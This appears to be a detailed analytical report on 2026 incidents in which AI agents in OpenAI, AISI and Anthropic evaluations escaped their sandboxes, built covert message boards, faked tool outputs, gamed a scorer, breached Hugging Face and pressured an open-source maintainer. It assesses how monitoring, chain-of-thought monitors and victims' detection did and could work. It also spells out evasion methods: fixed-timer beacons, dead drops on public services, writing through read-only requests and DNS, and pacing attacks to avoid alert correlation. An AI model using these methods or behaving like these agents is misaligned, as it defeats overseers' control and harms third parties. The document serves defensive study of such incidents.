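OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study what the agents had done. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files.

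In July OpenAI said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR later found that their main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack was unnecessary.

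The part of the package server that the agents used as their main board held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, two weeks after the rebuild had emptied the server. About 1.2 million of these were messages or fragments of files that the agents were passing to each other, all beginning with the same two letters. From a sample of the remaining 18.8 million, the researchers judged that over 90% came from agents cheating on their tasks and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use.

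This is the reverse of the usual base-rate problem. If those estimates are right, a random sample of 20 entries from that part of the server on 20 July would have contained, on average, at most one innocent entry. The estimates are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol picked the sample and the researchers made only an initial inspection. The share of bad entries may also have been much lower on 8 July, when an alert would have been most useful. Even so, counting new entries, or checking a few of them each day, would probably have exposed the board well before 20 July.

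Linking messages to agents was difficult even with the transcripts, and an on-call engineer responding to an alert could not have done it in a morning. The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had found by searching for the board's name. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. They then looked for the action that had produced each of 100 random messages. Based on the results, they think the agents in their data account for well over 95% of the board's activity.

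The investigation was independent only within limits that OpenAI helped to set. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied the data, and the researchers could not search its systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says that any important redaction is marked in the text. Their agreement ruled out assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. The researchers therefore can't confirm which alerts fired, and OpenAI is the only source for that part of the timeline.

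There was so much text that the researchers also had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR lists several mistakes these AI readers made and expects that others remain. The number of participants is fairly reliable because it can be checked by searching the text. The account of what the agents in the attack wanted depends more on the AI readers' summaries, although many direct quotations support it.

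### Sensing, interpretation and response

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation. That is fair for 8 to 13 July, when the agents reached the internet, built a message board and ran into the outbound controls. OpenAI reports no alert about any of these events. They must have left traces in various logs, but no system turned those traces into a warning.

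The refused connection of 9 July seems to be the best missed opportunity, because it came from an agent that had already broken out of its container and controlled the host machine. Agents in ordinary containers probably try forbidden addresses all the time, if only because they run scripts written for machines with internet access, so an alert for every refusal would be useless. But if OpenAI's logs distinguished the host's own connections from the container's, a refused connection from the host should have been rare enough for a person to examine. The three failed requests of 6 July are weaker evidence, since a mistyped package address might look much the same.

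On 27 June, by contrast, the sensor raised an alert, one day after the agents gained administrator rights. Responders traced the sweep to the right evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package server both to communicate and to move through the network. The run continued even though responders knew most of the important facts two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI does not explain the decision. One likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, so a port sweep, or almost any other activity that triggers a hacking alert, can look like part of the test. This is an unusually awkward case of the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described, because the responders had to judge whether this particular hacking was part of the exercise.

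A team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders of 27 June had seen the board again. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 July the board's existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both observations among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better network sensors would not have helped here, because people had already found the board twice.

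OpenAI responded vigorously on 5 July but interpreted the incident too narrowly, as the compromise of a server. It blocked the flaw, revoked the credentials, rebuilt the machine and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. Those steps would be a good way to shut out an external intruder, but the intrusion came from OpenAI's own workload, which OpenAI started again on 7 July with access to the rebuilt server. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and about three hours after the earliest run in METR's data began.

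They came back so quickly partly because of how OpenAI had trained them. The research model was in training in May and June, while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings and communicating through improvised channels, habits that repairing the server did not remove.

For the same reason, stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that started on 7 July or later, and they independently rediscovered what they could do with the package server. A correct diagnosis in June could have led OpenAI to cut high-risk agents off from the server altogether, a step it took only on 20 July.

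On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert at 12:03 and the first steps to stop the runs at 17:37. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of a machine that hosted the package server and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to interfere with the sensors, but it couldn't have relied on the tool for long once the agents had those credentials.

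OpenAI's August technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary from the same month says they "should have". The 27 June alert, at least, supports the stronger wording.

### The claim about chain-of-thought monitoring

A chain-of-thought monitor checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

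The technical report gives enough times to test whether this is possible. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on 11 July.

| Event that might have triggered a page | Time (UTC) | Hours before the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access | 8 July, 00:06 | 76.5 |
| Agents start a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 60.6 |
| Agents run code in the Modal customer's sandbox | 9 July, 08:30 | 44.1 |
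| An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 19.0 |

To page staff more than a day ahead of the breach, the monitor would have had to react before the agents shared the Hugging Face credentials. If the breach instead means the first command an agent ran on a Hugging Face machine, at 16:07 on 11 July, a page sent when the agents shared the credentials would also have been early enough. OpenAI doesn't specify which event would have set off the page or which moment it counts as the breach.

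The agents' reasoning contained plenty that a monitor could have flagged. One agent called the package server's storage "a covert mailbox among agents". Many were interested in faking the records of their actions, but METR found that they did not seem interested in manipulating their reasoning. By about 05:00 on 9 July, 76 agents had posted on the main board. If a monitor had a 5% chance of catching each one, and those chances were independent, it would have had a 2% chance of missing them all. They were not independent, because most of the agents were copies of the same model, and a monitor that overlooks a problem in one copy's reasoning is likely to overlook it in the others'. Still, the reasoning was explicit and there were nearly two days to go, so it's plausible that a competent monitor would have flagged something in time.

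It is much less clear how well the same monitor would do in a future incident. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It then judged the monitor on that same incident, so we can infer little from the result about how the earlier version would have done or how the current one will handle unfamiliar misbehaviour.

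OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and the base-rate problem applies here too. The July experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents, all of which had reason to write about exploits because that was their task. If the monitor wrongly flagged even 1% of them, staff would get hundreds of false alerts and might treat the next alert as they treated the port sweep.

The claim covers only the alert, not how staff would have responded to it. On 27 June staff received an alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. An alert that quoted the agent's reasoning would have been harder to explain away, because a hacking test might include a port sweep but not a covert mailbox. This is probably the best argument for the monitor, since it would have helped with interpretation, where OpenAI failed worst. But in May the internal team had seen both the message board and the forbidden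 internet access, and that did not lead to an adequate response either.

METR's experience gives another reason for caution. When its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, the model often adopted the agent's point of view, and it missed some cases in which agents had faked tool outputs. OpenAI does not say which model its monitor uses, but it says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. METR, however, found faked outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI supplied. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one the researchers received. The faking was small in scale, and the setup steps remained visible in the transcripts, so it probably would not have hidden the July activity from a careful reader.

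No outsider has checked the claim, because the researchers' remit did not include safeguards. A fair test would apply a frozen version of the monitor to a large number of ordinary runs mixed with incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve it, and would report both misses and false alarms.

The message board first appeared in training runs in May, when OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning in many such runs. OpenAI hasn't said whether the monitored runs included those with the message board, though it could check this in its own records. If they did, the monitor used at the time either missed weeks of this behaviour or raised alerts that led to nothing.

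## Hugging Face, July 2026: finding an AI intruder from the victim's side

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The agents were acting without human instruction, but Hugging Face had no transcripts of their reasoning and had to treat them like any other attacker. It published its findings in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and, at greater length, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July.

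### The size of the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary of its timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The recovered actions span four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. For the first two days, the agents were working from other companies' machines. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday and were active there for about two and a half days. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its own wording on this.

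The agents' activity peaked on Saturday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on Thursday, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, which process the data sets that users upload. They also gained full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five data sets that seemed related to the benchmark they were trying to beat.

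These counts come mostly from logs that the agents left on the sandbox they had taken over from a Modal customer, so they do not measure what Hugging Face's monitoring registered at the time. Hugging Face obtained some of those logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched them to its own records.

### A command channel on the victim's own platform

On the Saturday, an agent installed a small control program on compromised workers. According to OpenAI, the program fetched a command file every five seconds from a public data set on Hugging Face's own platform, ran any new commands, and uploaded the results to the same data set for the agents to collect. It never connected to the agents directly. When it started on a new worker, it uploaded a description of the machine.

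A worker that checks for instructions every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day, nearly as many as the recovered actions in the whole campaign. If all 41 workers had run the program without a break, they would have made 708,480 requests a day, or about eight a second. The real numbers were probably lower, because running a command and uploading the result takes time. OpenAI does not report how many workers ran the program or for how long.

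Regular requests like these are a classic sign of a beacon. A compromised machine can't know when its next order will arrive, so its program has to keep asking, and the simplest way to do that is with a fixed timer. Most traffic that people cause is much less even. If requests arrive at random, with an average gap of five seconds, the standard deviation of the gaps is also about five seconds. With a timer, the gaps might vary by only a tenth of a second because of delays on the network. The ratio of standard deviation to average is then 0.02 instead of 1, and a monitor can calculate it without decrypting anything. An hour of polling provides about 720 gaps, which is plenty. (If the program keeps one connection open throughout, a flow record shows only a single long connection, and the monitor needs the times of individual packets.)

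A lot of harmless software also runs on timers, so an analyst who finds regular traffic normally checks its destination next. A server that regularly polls an unknown address deserves attention, but these workers were polling Hugging Face, and fetching data sets from there was their job. An allowlist would have had to include Hugging Face, and a reputation check would have passed it. A volume alarm would not have helped either. If each exchange took five kilobytes, a full day of polling would come to about 86 megabytes, less than many single data sets.

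Human attackers also benefit from using familiar destinations. *Update on Attacks by Threat Group APT-C-60 in 2026* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency centre, JPCERT/CC, describes a group that stored malware on the developer services GitHub, GitLab, Codeberg and jsDelivr. JPCERT/CC notes that company networks often allow such services, so the destination alone is a poor guide to whether traffic is malicious. Other malware uses AI services as a relay.

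Unlike most victims, Hugging Face owned the destination of the traffic, so it could check its own request logs to see which file each worker had requested. Another company would have recorded little more than encrypted traffic to a well-known website. A worker normally moves from one data set to another, whereas the control program requested the same small file up to 12 times a minute. The repetition is a much stronger sign than the timing, and a simple count of requests per worker and file would have revealed it. The uploads would have been a further clue if workers do not ordinarily write to users' data sets. In its disclosure, Hugging Face says that the agents ran their command channels through public services, but it does not say that the polling raised the alarm.

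Anyone else could also have read the agents' files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat-intelligence team's automatic monitoring found two of the agents' public repositories during the attack. The team listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including stolen files, command output and four command-and-control programs. The agents had uploaded all this between 17:01 UTC on Saturday and 01:38 on Sunday. One file held a cloud credential that was still valid when the agents posted it. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so it might also have caught the intruders through its scanning of uploads.

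### What raised the alarm

Hugging Face says it found the attack through "AI-assisted detection". It collects security telemetry, meaning logs and alerts from its systems, and uses language models to separate likely incidents from routine activity. It attributes the discovery of the agents to correlating several signals rather than to any single anomaly.

This fits the arithmetic of combining tests, because engineers open command shells on workers, read stored secrets and create new containers, but all three seldom involve the same worker in one night. A language model may be useful here because it can read two alerts from different systems and judge whether they are related, without anyone having to write a rule in advance for each combination.

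It is hard to know how much the language models added. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no false-alarm rate and no count of the other incidents the models ranked as serious that month, so the system's precision is unknown. Ordinary correlation rules might have found the same connections. Elastic, which sells security software, claims that its existing rules already watch for the kinds of behaviour involved at each stage of this attack. That claim is easier to make after reading the victim's timeline, but most of the behaviour was familiar.

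Hugging Face does not name the signals in its disclosure either, but OpenAI's technical report lists the agents' actions, most of which would leave a record in a fairly predictable place. In the table below, a cluster is a group of machines that run containers and are managed together.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Where a record would be likely |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Got a worker to return some of its own files | Application log |
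| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a worker | Host |
| 11 July, evening | Collected results from workers through a public data set | Network and the platform's request log |
| 11 July, around midnight | Used a worker's account to read a secret, then listed about 54 clusters and other destinations | Identity and cluster audit logs |
| 12 July, early | Created a privileged container in a connected cluster | Cluster audit log |
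| 11–13 July | Added the Modal customer's sandbox to Hugging Face's private network (VPN) | Identity system and network |
| 13 July | Changed a private code repository so that a build system sent out a beacon | Source-control log and network |

Network sensors could have contributed to three of the seven rows. The other four concern programs, accounts and permissions, which a boundary firewall does not record. Hugging Face similarly highlights logs from its processing machines, containers and application programming interface (API), the service through which other programs make requests, as evidence it used afterwards. It does not mention flow records.

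SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine identities (accounts that belong to software) that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". Listing dozens of clusters is far outside the normal activity of a data-set worker's account. The calls that set off OpenAI's alert of 19 July were similarly unusual for its package server.

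### From entry to response

About 58 hours passed between the first leak from a Hugging Face machine, early on Saturday, and the agents' last recovered action on Monday. Dubach also dates the end of their access to that Monday. Hugging Face must have detected the intrusion before it ended, in less than three days, because it retrieved the logs from the Modal sandbox while trying to stop the agents. The disclosure does not give the time of the first alert or of the first human response to it, so it does not show how much of the delay came from the software and how much from the staff.

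The weekend probably accounts for part of the delay. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that a serious signal on a Saturday had not always done so. For example, an alert raised at the agents' first command on Saturday afternoon would have gone unread for 40 hours if nobody had checked until 8 a.m. on Monday.

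Of the recovered actions dated Saturday or later, the agents had carried out 91% by the end of Sunday. According to OpenAI's report, they went from running code on one worker to administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours. A team that arrived on Sunday morning would have been too late to prevent them from gaining that control, but it could have stopped much of the later theft.

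This was still quick by the usual standards. According to Mandiant, organisations that found an intrusion themselves in 2025 took a median of nine days to do so. But counting days is a poor way to compare this intrusion with human ones, because the threat-intelligence team in SC Media estimates that human intruders would normally have spread the same work over weeks or months. Hugging Face lost control of several clusters even though it reacted faster than most companies do.

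Hugging Face may also have had an earlier chance to notice the agents. In September, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times). Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing for a way in, and found no sign that they succeeded. Wiedermann-Moeller blames OpenAI for missing this, but Hugging Face received the files and might also have been able to spot them. It did not answer Reuters' questions, so it is unclear whether its monitoring detected them. A few strange files would have been very hard to pick out on a site where anyone can upload data in almost any format.

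### Whether speed made the agents easier to see

On the Saturday, their busiest day, the agents averaged 320 recovered actions an hour, or about five a minute for 24 hours. No single person could keep that up, so the pace was good evidence that the intruder was automated. But five extra actions a minute would not stand out in the traffic of a large public website, so an alarm based on the number of requests would probably not have gone off.

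An intruder's speed helps a defender who correlates signals. If the software links alerts about the same system that occur within 24 hours of each other, an intruder who sets off six alerts in 13 hours produces one group of six, which looks serious. If the intruder sets off only one alert a week, the alerts stay separate, and an analyst may well dismiss each of them. The agents' speed therefore probably made Hugging Face's method work better. Defenders can't rely on this, though, because an AI system doesn't have to hurry. An agent that waited a few days between steps would keep its alerts from being grouped, and its activity would no longer look like that of a human who never rests.

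In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face argues that AI agents can try more routes, replace failed ones faster, and increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Its investigators had to separate real damage from decoy activity among more than 17,000 events. They used language models for this too, and report that they finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

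Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own hardware, which also meant that the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident, which seems sensible for any company that expects an attack this fast.

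### What the sandboxes and relays cost

The Modal customer's sandbox, from which the agents ran most of the campaign, at first had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters. The agents sent commands through data sets and collected the output through data sets and the public API, so no flow record could link the sandbox to the machines that ran the commands. Hugging Face had to compare the contents of both sets of logs to make that link.

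The agents also worked through short-lived sandboxes, temporary tunnels and public text-sharing sites, and they moved their command channels from one public service to another. This makes blocking by address nearly useless, because a temporary sandbox may be gone by the time a defender blocks it, and blocking a public service also affects its ordinary users. OpenAI describes one case in which agents used a website screenshot service to query Hugging Face's API and read the answer from the picture. Hugging Face's log of that request would show the screenshot service as the visitor.

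When a short-lived machine disappears, its logs are lost too. Hugging Face was fortunate that the agents kept returning to one sandbox and that it could recover some of the records there. Those records were incomplete and partly encrypted, and the investigators deciphered most but not all of the agents' programs. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines also disagree about when the agents began running code in an outside sandbox. Dubach, using Hugging Face's reconstruction, puts the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI says the agents first ran code in the Modal customer's sandbox at 08:30.

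More evidence turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by outside researchers, describes almost a million links that the agents had created on a public link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of a program and the address of the next link. After following these chains for two weeks, the researchers had decoded more than 80,000 programs and messages, in hundreds of encodings. They also found that the agents had sent some data out in DNS requests, which most networks have to let through.

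The researchers' total is four and a half times the number of actions Hugging Face had recovered, but the two are not directly comparable because the links include scripts that agents may never have run. Hugging Face told the researchers that the programs duplicated ones it already had. It knew the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list, which had been public for over two months and contained some of its credentials, which it had revoked in July. The episode shows that a victim's own monitoring covers little of what an intruder stores on other people's websites.

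### Whose agents they were

By 16 July, Hugging Face had correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack, but it did not know which model the system used. The addresses in its logs led to intermediaries, and the accounts belonged to ordinary users whose credentials the agents had found online. It reported the attack to law enforcement. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its agents.

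The answer came from OpenAI on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials in an account with an outside storage service. The agents had used the account as a staging area for stolen credentials and attack programs. Hugging Face's investigators had found the same account, two of the credentials, and the hostname of OpenAI's package server.

The server name is the strongest of these three links. The agents had collected many credentials from public web pages, where an unrelated intruder could have found the same ones, and the password to the storage account had also been exposed publicly. It is much harder to explain why the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network appeared in Hugging Face's evidence unless the attack had passed through that server. All three links together made coincidence very unlikely. The identification relied on the contents of files and logs,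 and traffic patterns played no part in it.

Reuters reported in July that the companies first communicated around 20 July, so its sources may not have counted OpenAI's enquiry as a customer on 17 July. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters article but did not specify them when asked. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July included no hostnames or account names. Companies often withhold these details during an investigation to avoid warning the attacker. If Hugging Face already had the server's name by then, publishing it might have let OpenAI recognise its own machine up to four days earlier, before its agents took over more of its infrastructure on 19 July.

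## Agents with permitted web access: the German wiki and the evaluation incidents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to reach the open internet, so each outside connection broke a rule that a monitor could in principle have checked. Other agents in 2026 had permission to use the web, or ran in tests whose operators had left web access open by mistake. Much of their misconduct used the same kinds of connection as their assigned work. No human attacker took part in any of these cases.

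### A message board on a public wiki

In May and June, OpenAI ran agents on a timed research exercise. In each of five rounds, an agent had to look up a statistic about the next item on a shuffled list of states or countries. According to TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*, the first round allowed fifteen minutes and later ones sixty seconds. Many agents worked through the same list in the same order but at different speeds, so an agent that was ahead could leave answers for the others if it had somewhere to post them. One agent posted the figure for Nevada, and another that got the Nevada question twenty minutes later answered it instantly.

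OpenAI let these agents read web pages but tried to stop them from posting anything. From 11 May, the agents left test edits on the practice pages of public wikis. On 24 May, they began posting on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. Their activity peaked in the week from 16 June, when they made about 13,000 edits (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). It stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

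Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three colleagues published the evidence on 4 September. The totals in the press differ in what they cover. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined, including about 17,000 on DSEWiki. Reuters gives a looser figure of "more than 15,000" edits for DSEWiki alone. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) mentions "nearly 20,000" messages, which is probably the 18,000 rounded up.

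None of these figures is a count of agents. The posts on DSEWiki came from 3,700 different self-given names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. That averages fewer than five posts per name, but one agent could have used several names.

### How reading a page can leave a message

A browser normally sends one type of request to fetch a page and another to submit something, such as a comment. OpenAI's controls allowed the first type and refused the second, with a few exceptions. But websites follow this distinction only by convention. A request to fetch a page can also carry text in the page's address, such as search terms, and the server's software decides what to do with it. Most sites use it only to choose what to send back. DSEWiki's software, which dates from 2003, did not distinguish between the two types, so a request that OpenAI's controls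 classed as reading could change a page.

Some sites that visitors can't edit can still pass on messages. Independent researcher Kenneth DeGraff linked some of the agents' activity to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. Through these requests, the agents recorded one user's access key and their own queries to an FBI crime-statistics service in a log that anyone could read.

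An edit of this kind looks like a page view to a sensor at the network boundary, because in both cases a short encrypted request goes out and a page comes back. Even in the busiest week, the agents made only about 77 edits an hour, which is very little traffic for a company that runs thousands of agents. But it was far more than the wiki usually received. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that DSEWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In the busiest week, the agents made that many about every 15 minutes.

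OpenAI could see more of the traffic than an ordinary boundary sensor can. Its proxy told the two types of request apart, which required seeing inside the encryption, so it could presumably have recorded the full address of every page the agents requested. An address containing several sentences of English is unusually long, and it is odd for agents researching American statistics to keep returning to a German programming wiki. Each clue is weak alone, because search and advertising links can also be very long and agents with the same question naturally visit the same sites. Together, they would have been a good reason to open the page.

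However, the proxy's log was not entirely reliable. The proxy let agents submit data to a short list of trusted services, and TNW reports that one agent found a way to make another site pass for one of them. Four other agents did the same within twenty minutes. The log would probably have shown a trusted name for those requests, so a defender would have had to compare IP addresses to find the substitution.

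Some of the agents' other traffic was more conspicuous. They opened SSH tunnels through four public services and sent 197 edits through other cloud companies and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An SSH tunnel from a sandbox meant only for reading web pages should stand out at least as much as the one on Alibaba's training server. OpenAI hasn't said whether any of this traffic raised an alert.

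### The moderator and the researchers

The wiki's moderator noticed the edits on 2 June, nine days after they began, and cleaned them up as spam. When the agents began creating about 400 pages a day, he deleted around 100 a day, in alphabetical order. One agent worked out the order and gave its backup pages names that would come last, and others copied the tactic. The moderator could see that somebody was abusing the site but had no reliable way to find out who. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen such names.

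Von Arx and her colleague Cormac Slade Byrd found the wiki in late August, without access to any company's logs. They first asked what kind of site an agent in a restricted sandbox would need. It would have to be reachable from a command line, require no registration, allow bots and accept changes through read requests. They then asked Kimi K3, a language model from China, what kinds of software fitted that description, and its answers included early wikis. They chose Kimi to avoid setting off the safety filters on other models, much as Hugging Face had used an open-weight model to read its attack logs. The moderator had deleted many of the wiki's pages, but the team rebuilt them from its edit history.

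After that, other people could search for signatures. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who also traced OpenAI's agents to two Hugging Face accounts, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group of volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Most of the finds Axios describes are a handful of posts, and much of the evidence has not been independently confirmed. Searching for known phrases also misses agents that wrote differently.

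The attribution to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. Besides the account names, 98.5% of the suspected edits on DSEWiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI shares with many other customers. The researchers also found related traffic from OpenAI's web-fetching service. OpenAI acknowledged the DSEWiki incident on 5 September, which settled the attribution for that site. Volunteers have not traced most of the later finds to any company.

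### What OpenAI knew

Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's logs on 21 June, and the agents stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI staff learned of the activity and shut it down. This is plausible, but the exercise might have ended for another reason. The burst in July also means the route was still open to at least some agents. If the inference is right, somebody at OpenAI knew that agents were building message boards six days before the port-sweep alert on the internal network on 27 June.

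Reuters' sources, however, say that senior officials learned of the wiki some weeks before September and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The two dates could both be right if researchers stopped the runs in June without telling the leadership, which would resemble the handling of the internal message board. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August does not mention the wiki.

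According to four of Reuters' sources, some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. In a statement that Willison quotes, an OpenAI spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. That denial does not cover resistance from other colleagues.

OpenAI also disputes that it should have handled the wiki as a security incident. In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it considered the episode an instance of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) similar to ones it had already shared. OpenAI does not say in the statement when it found out. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed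 receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not give the date.

How OpenAI classified the wiki probably affected who investigated it. A security team would ask which other sites the agents had written to and whether the route was still open, while a research team might just record an interesting behaviour. OpenAI has since published a voluntary framework for reporting such behaviour, with six more examples.

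TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* goes too far in arguing that automated detection has never found an agent breakout at OpenAI or Anthropic. A security tool's alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion. It is also still unknown what drew OpenAI's attention to the wiki in June, which could have been a monitor, an employee reading transcripts or a complaint.

### Evaluations that reached real organisations

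The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made its discovery because of a network alert. In late July it ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks, which the agents had to break into to retrieve a flag. AISI gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

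The misbehaviour had started on 25 July, however. AISI was fortunate that the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Without them, it could have connected directly to GitHub, a normal place to download tools. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring and that it had built nothing to monitor the evaluation in real time.

AISI found the full extent of the problem by using software and expert readers to review the transcripts of every run. The review identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent invented several identities to pressure a project's maintainer into accepting its code. The maintainer refused, so someone outside AISI had caught the code, but AISI does not say that it received a warning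 from the maintainer.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts. OpenAI (2026) says in its own report on the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A network monitor would have recorded only two machines visiting GitHub.

Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, which is often enough to make an imperfect transcript monitor useful. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would have flagged nine of the ten bad runs and about six of the 112 good ones, and a person could easily have read all fifteen. The rate may be much lower in other tests, because AISI had set some tasks up wrongly, so that agents believed no legitimate solution existed, and because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

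Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model entered three real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Programmers' machines routinely connect to PyPI.

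Anthropic found these cases by auditing 141,006 past evaluation runs after OpenAI's first incident became public, according to TNW. Neither a network alert nor an outsider had exposed them in the roughly three months since April. TNW describes the audit as manual, but software presumably did most of the reading. Anthropic disclosed the results nine days after OpenAI's first statement, and reading every run once would take 11,750 hours at five minutes each.

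If each organisation corresponds to one run, about one run in 47,000 was bad. The monitor in the AISI example would then flag about 7,050 harmless runs along with the three bad ones. Network logs could help narrow the search. For example, in a test that should have had no internet access, an auditor could start with the runs that exchanged data with a public address.

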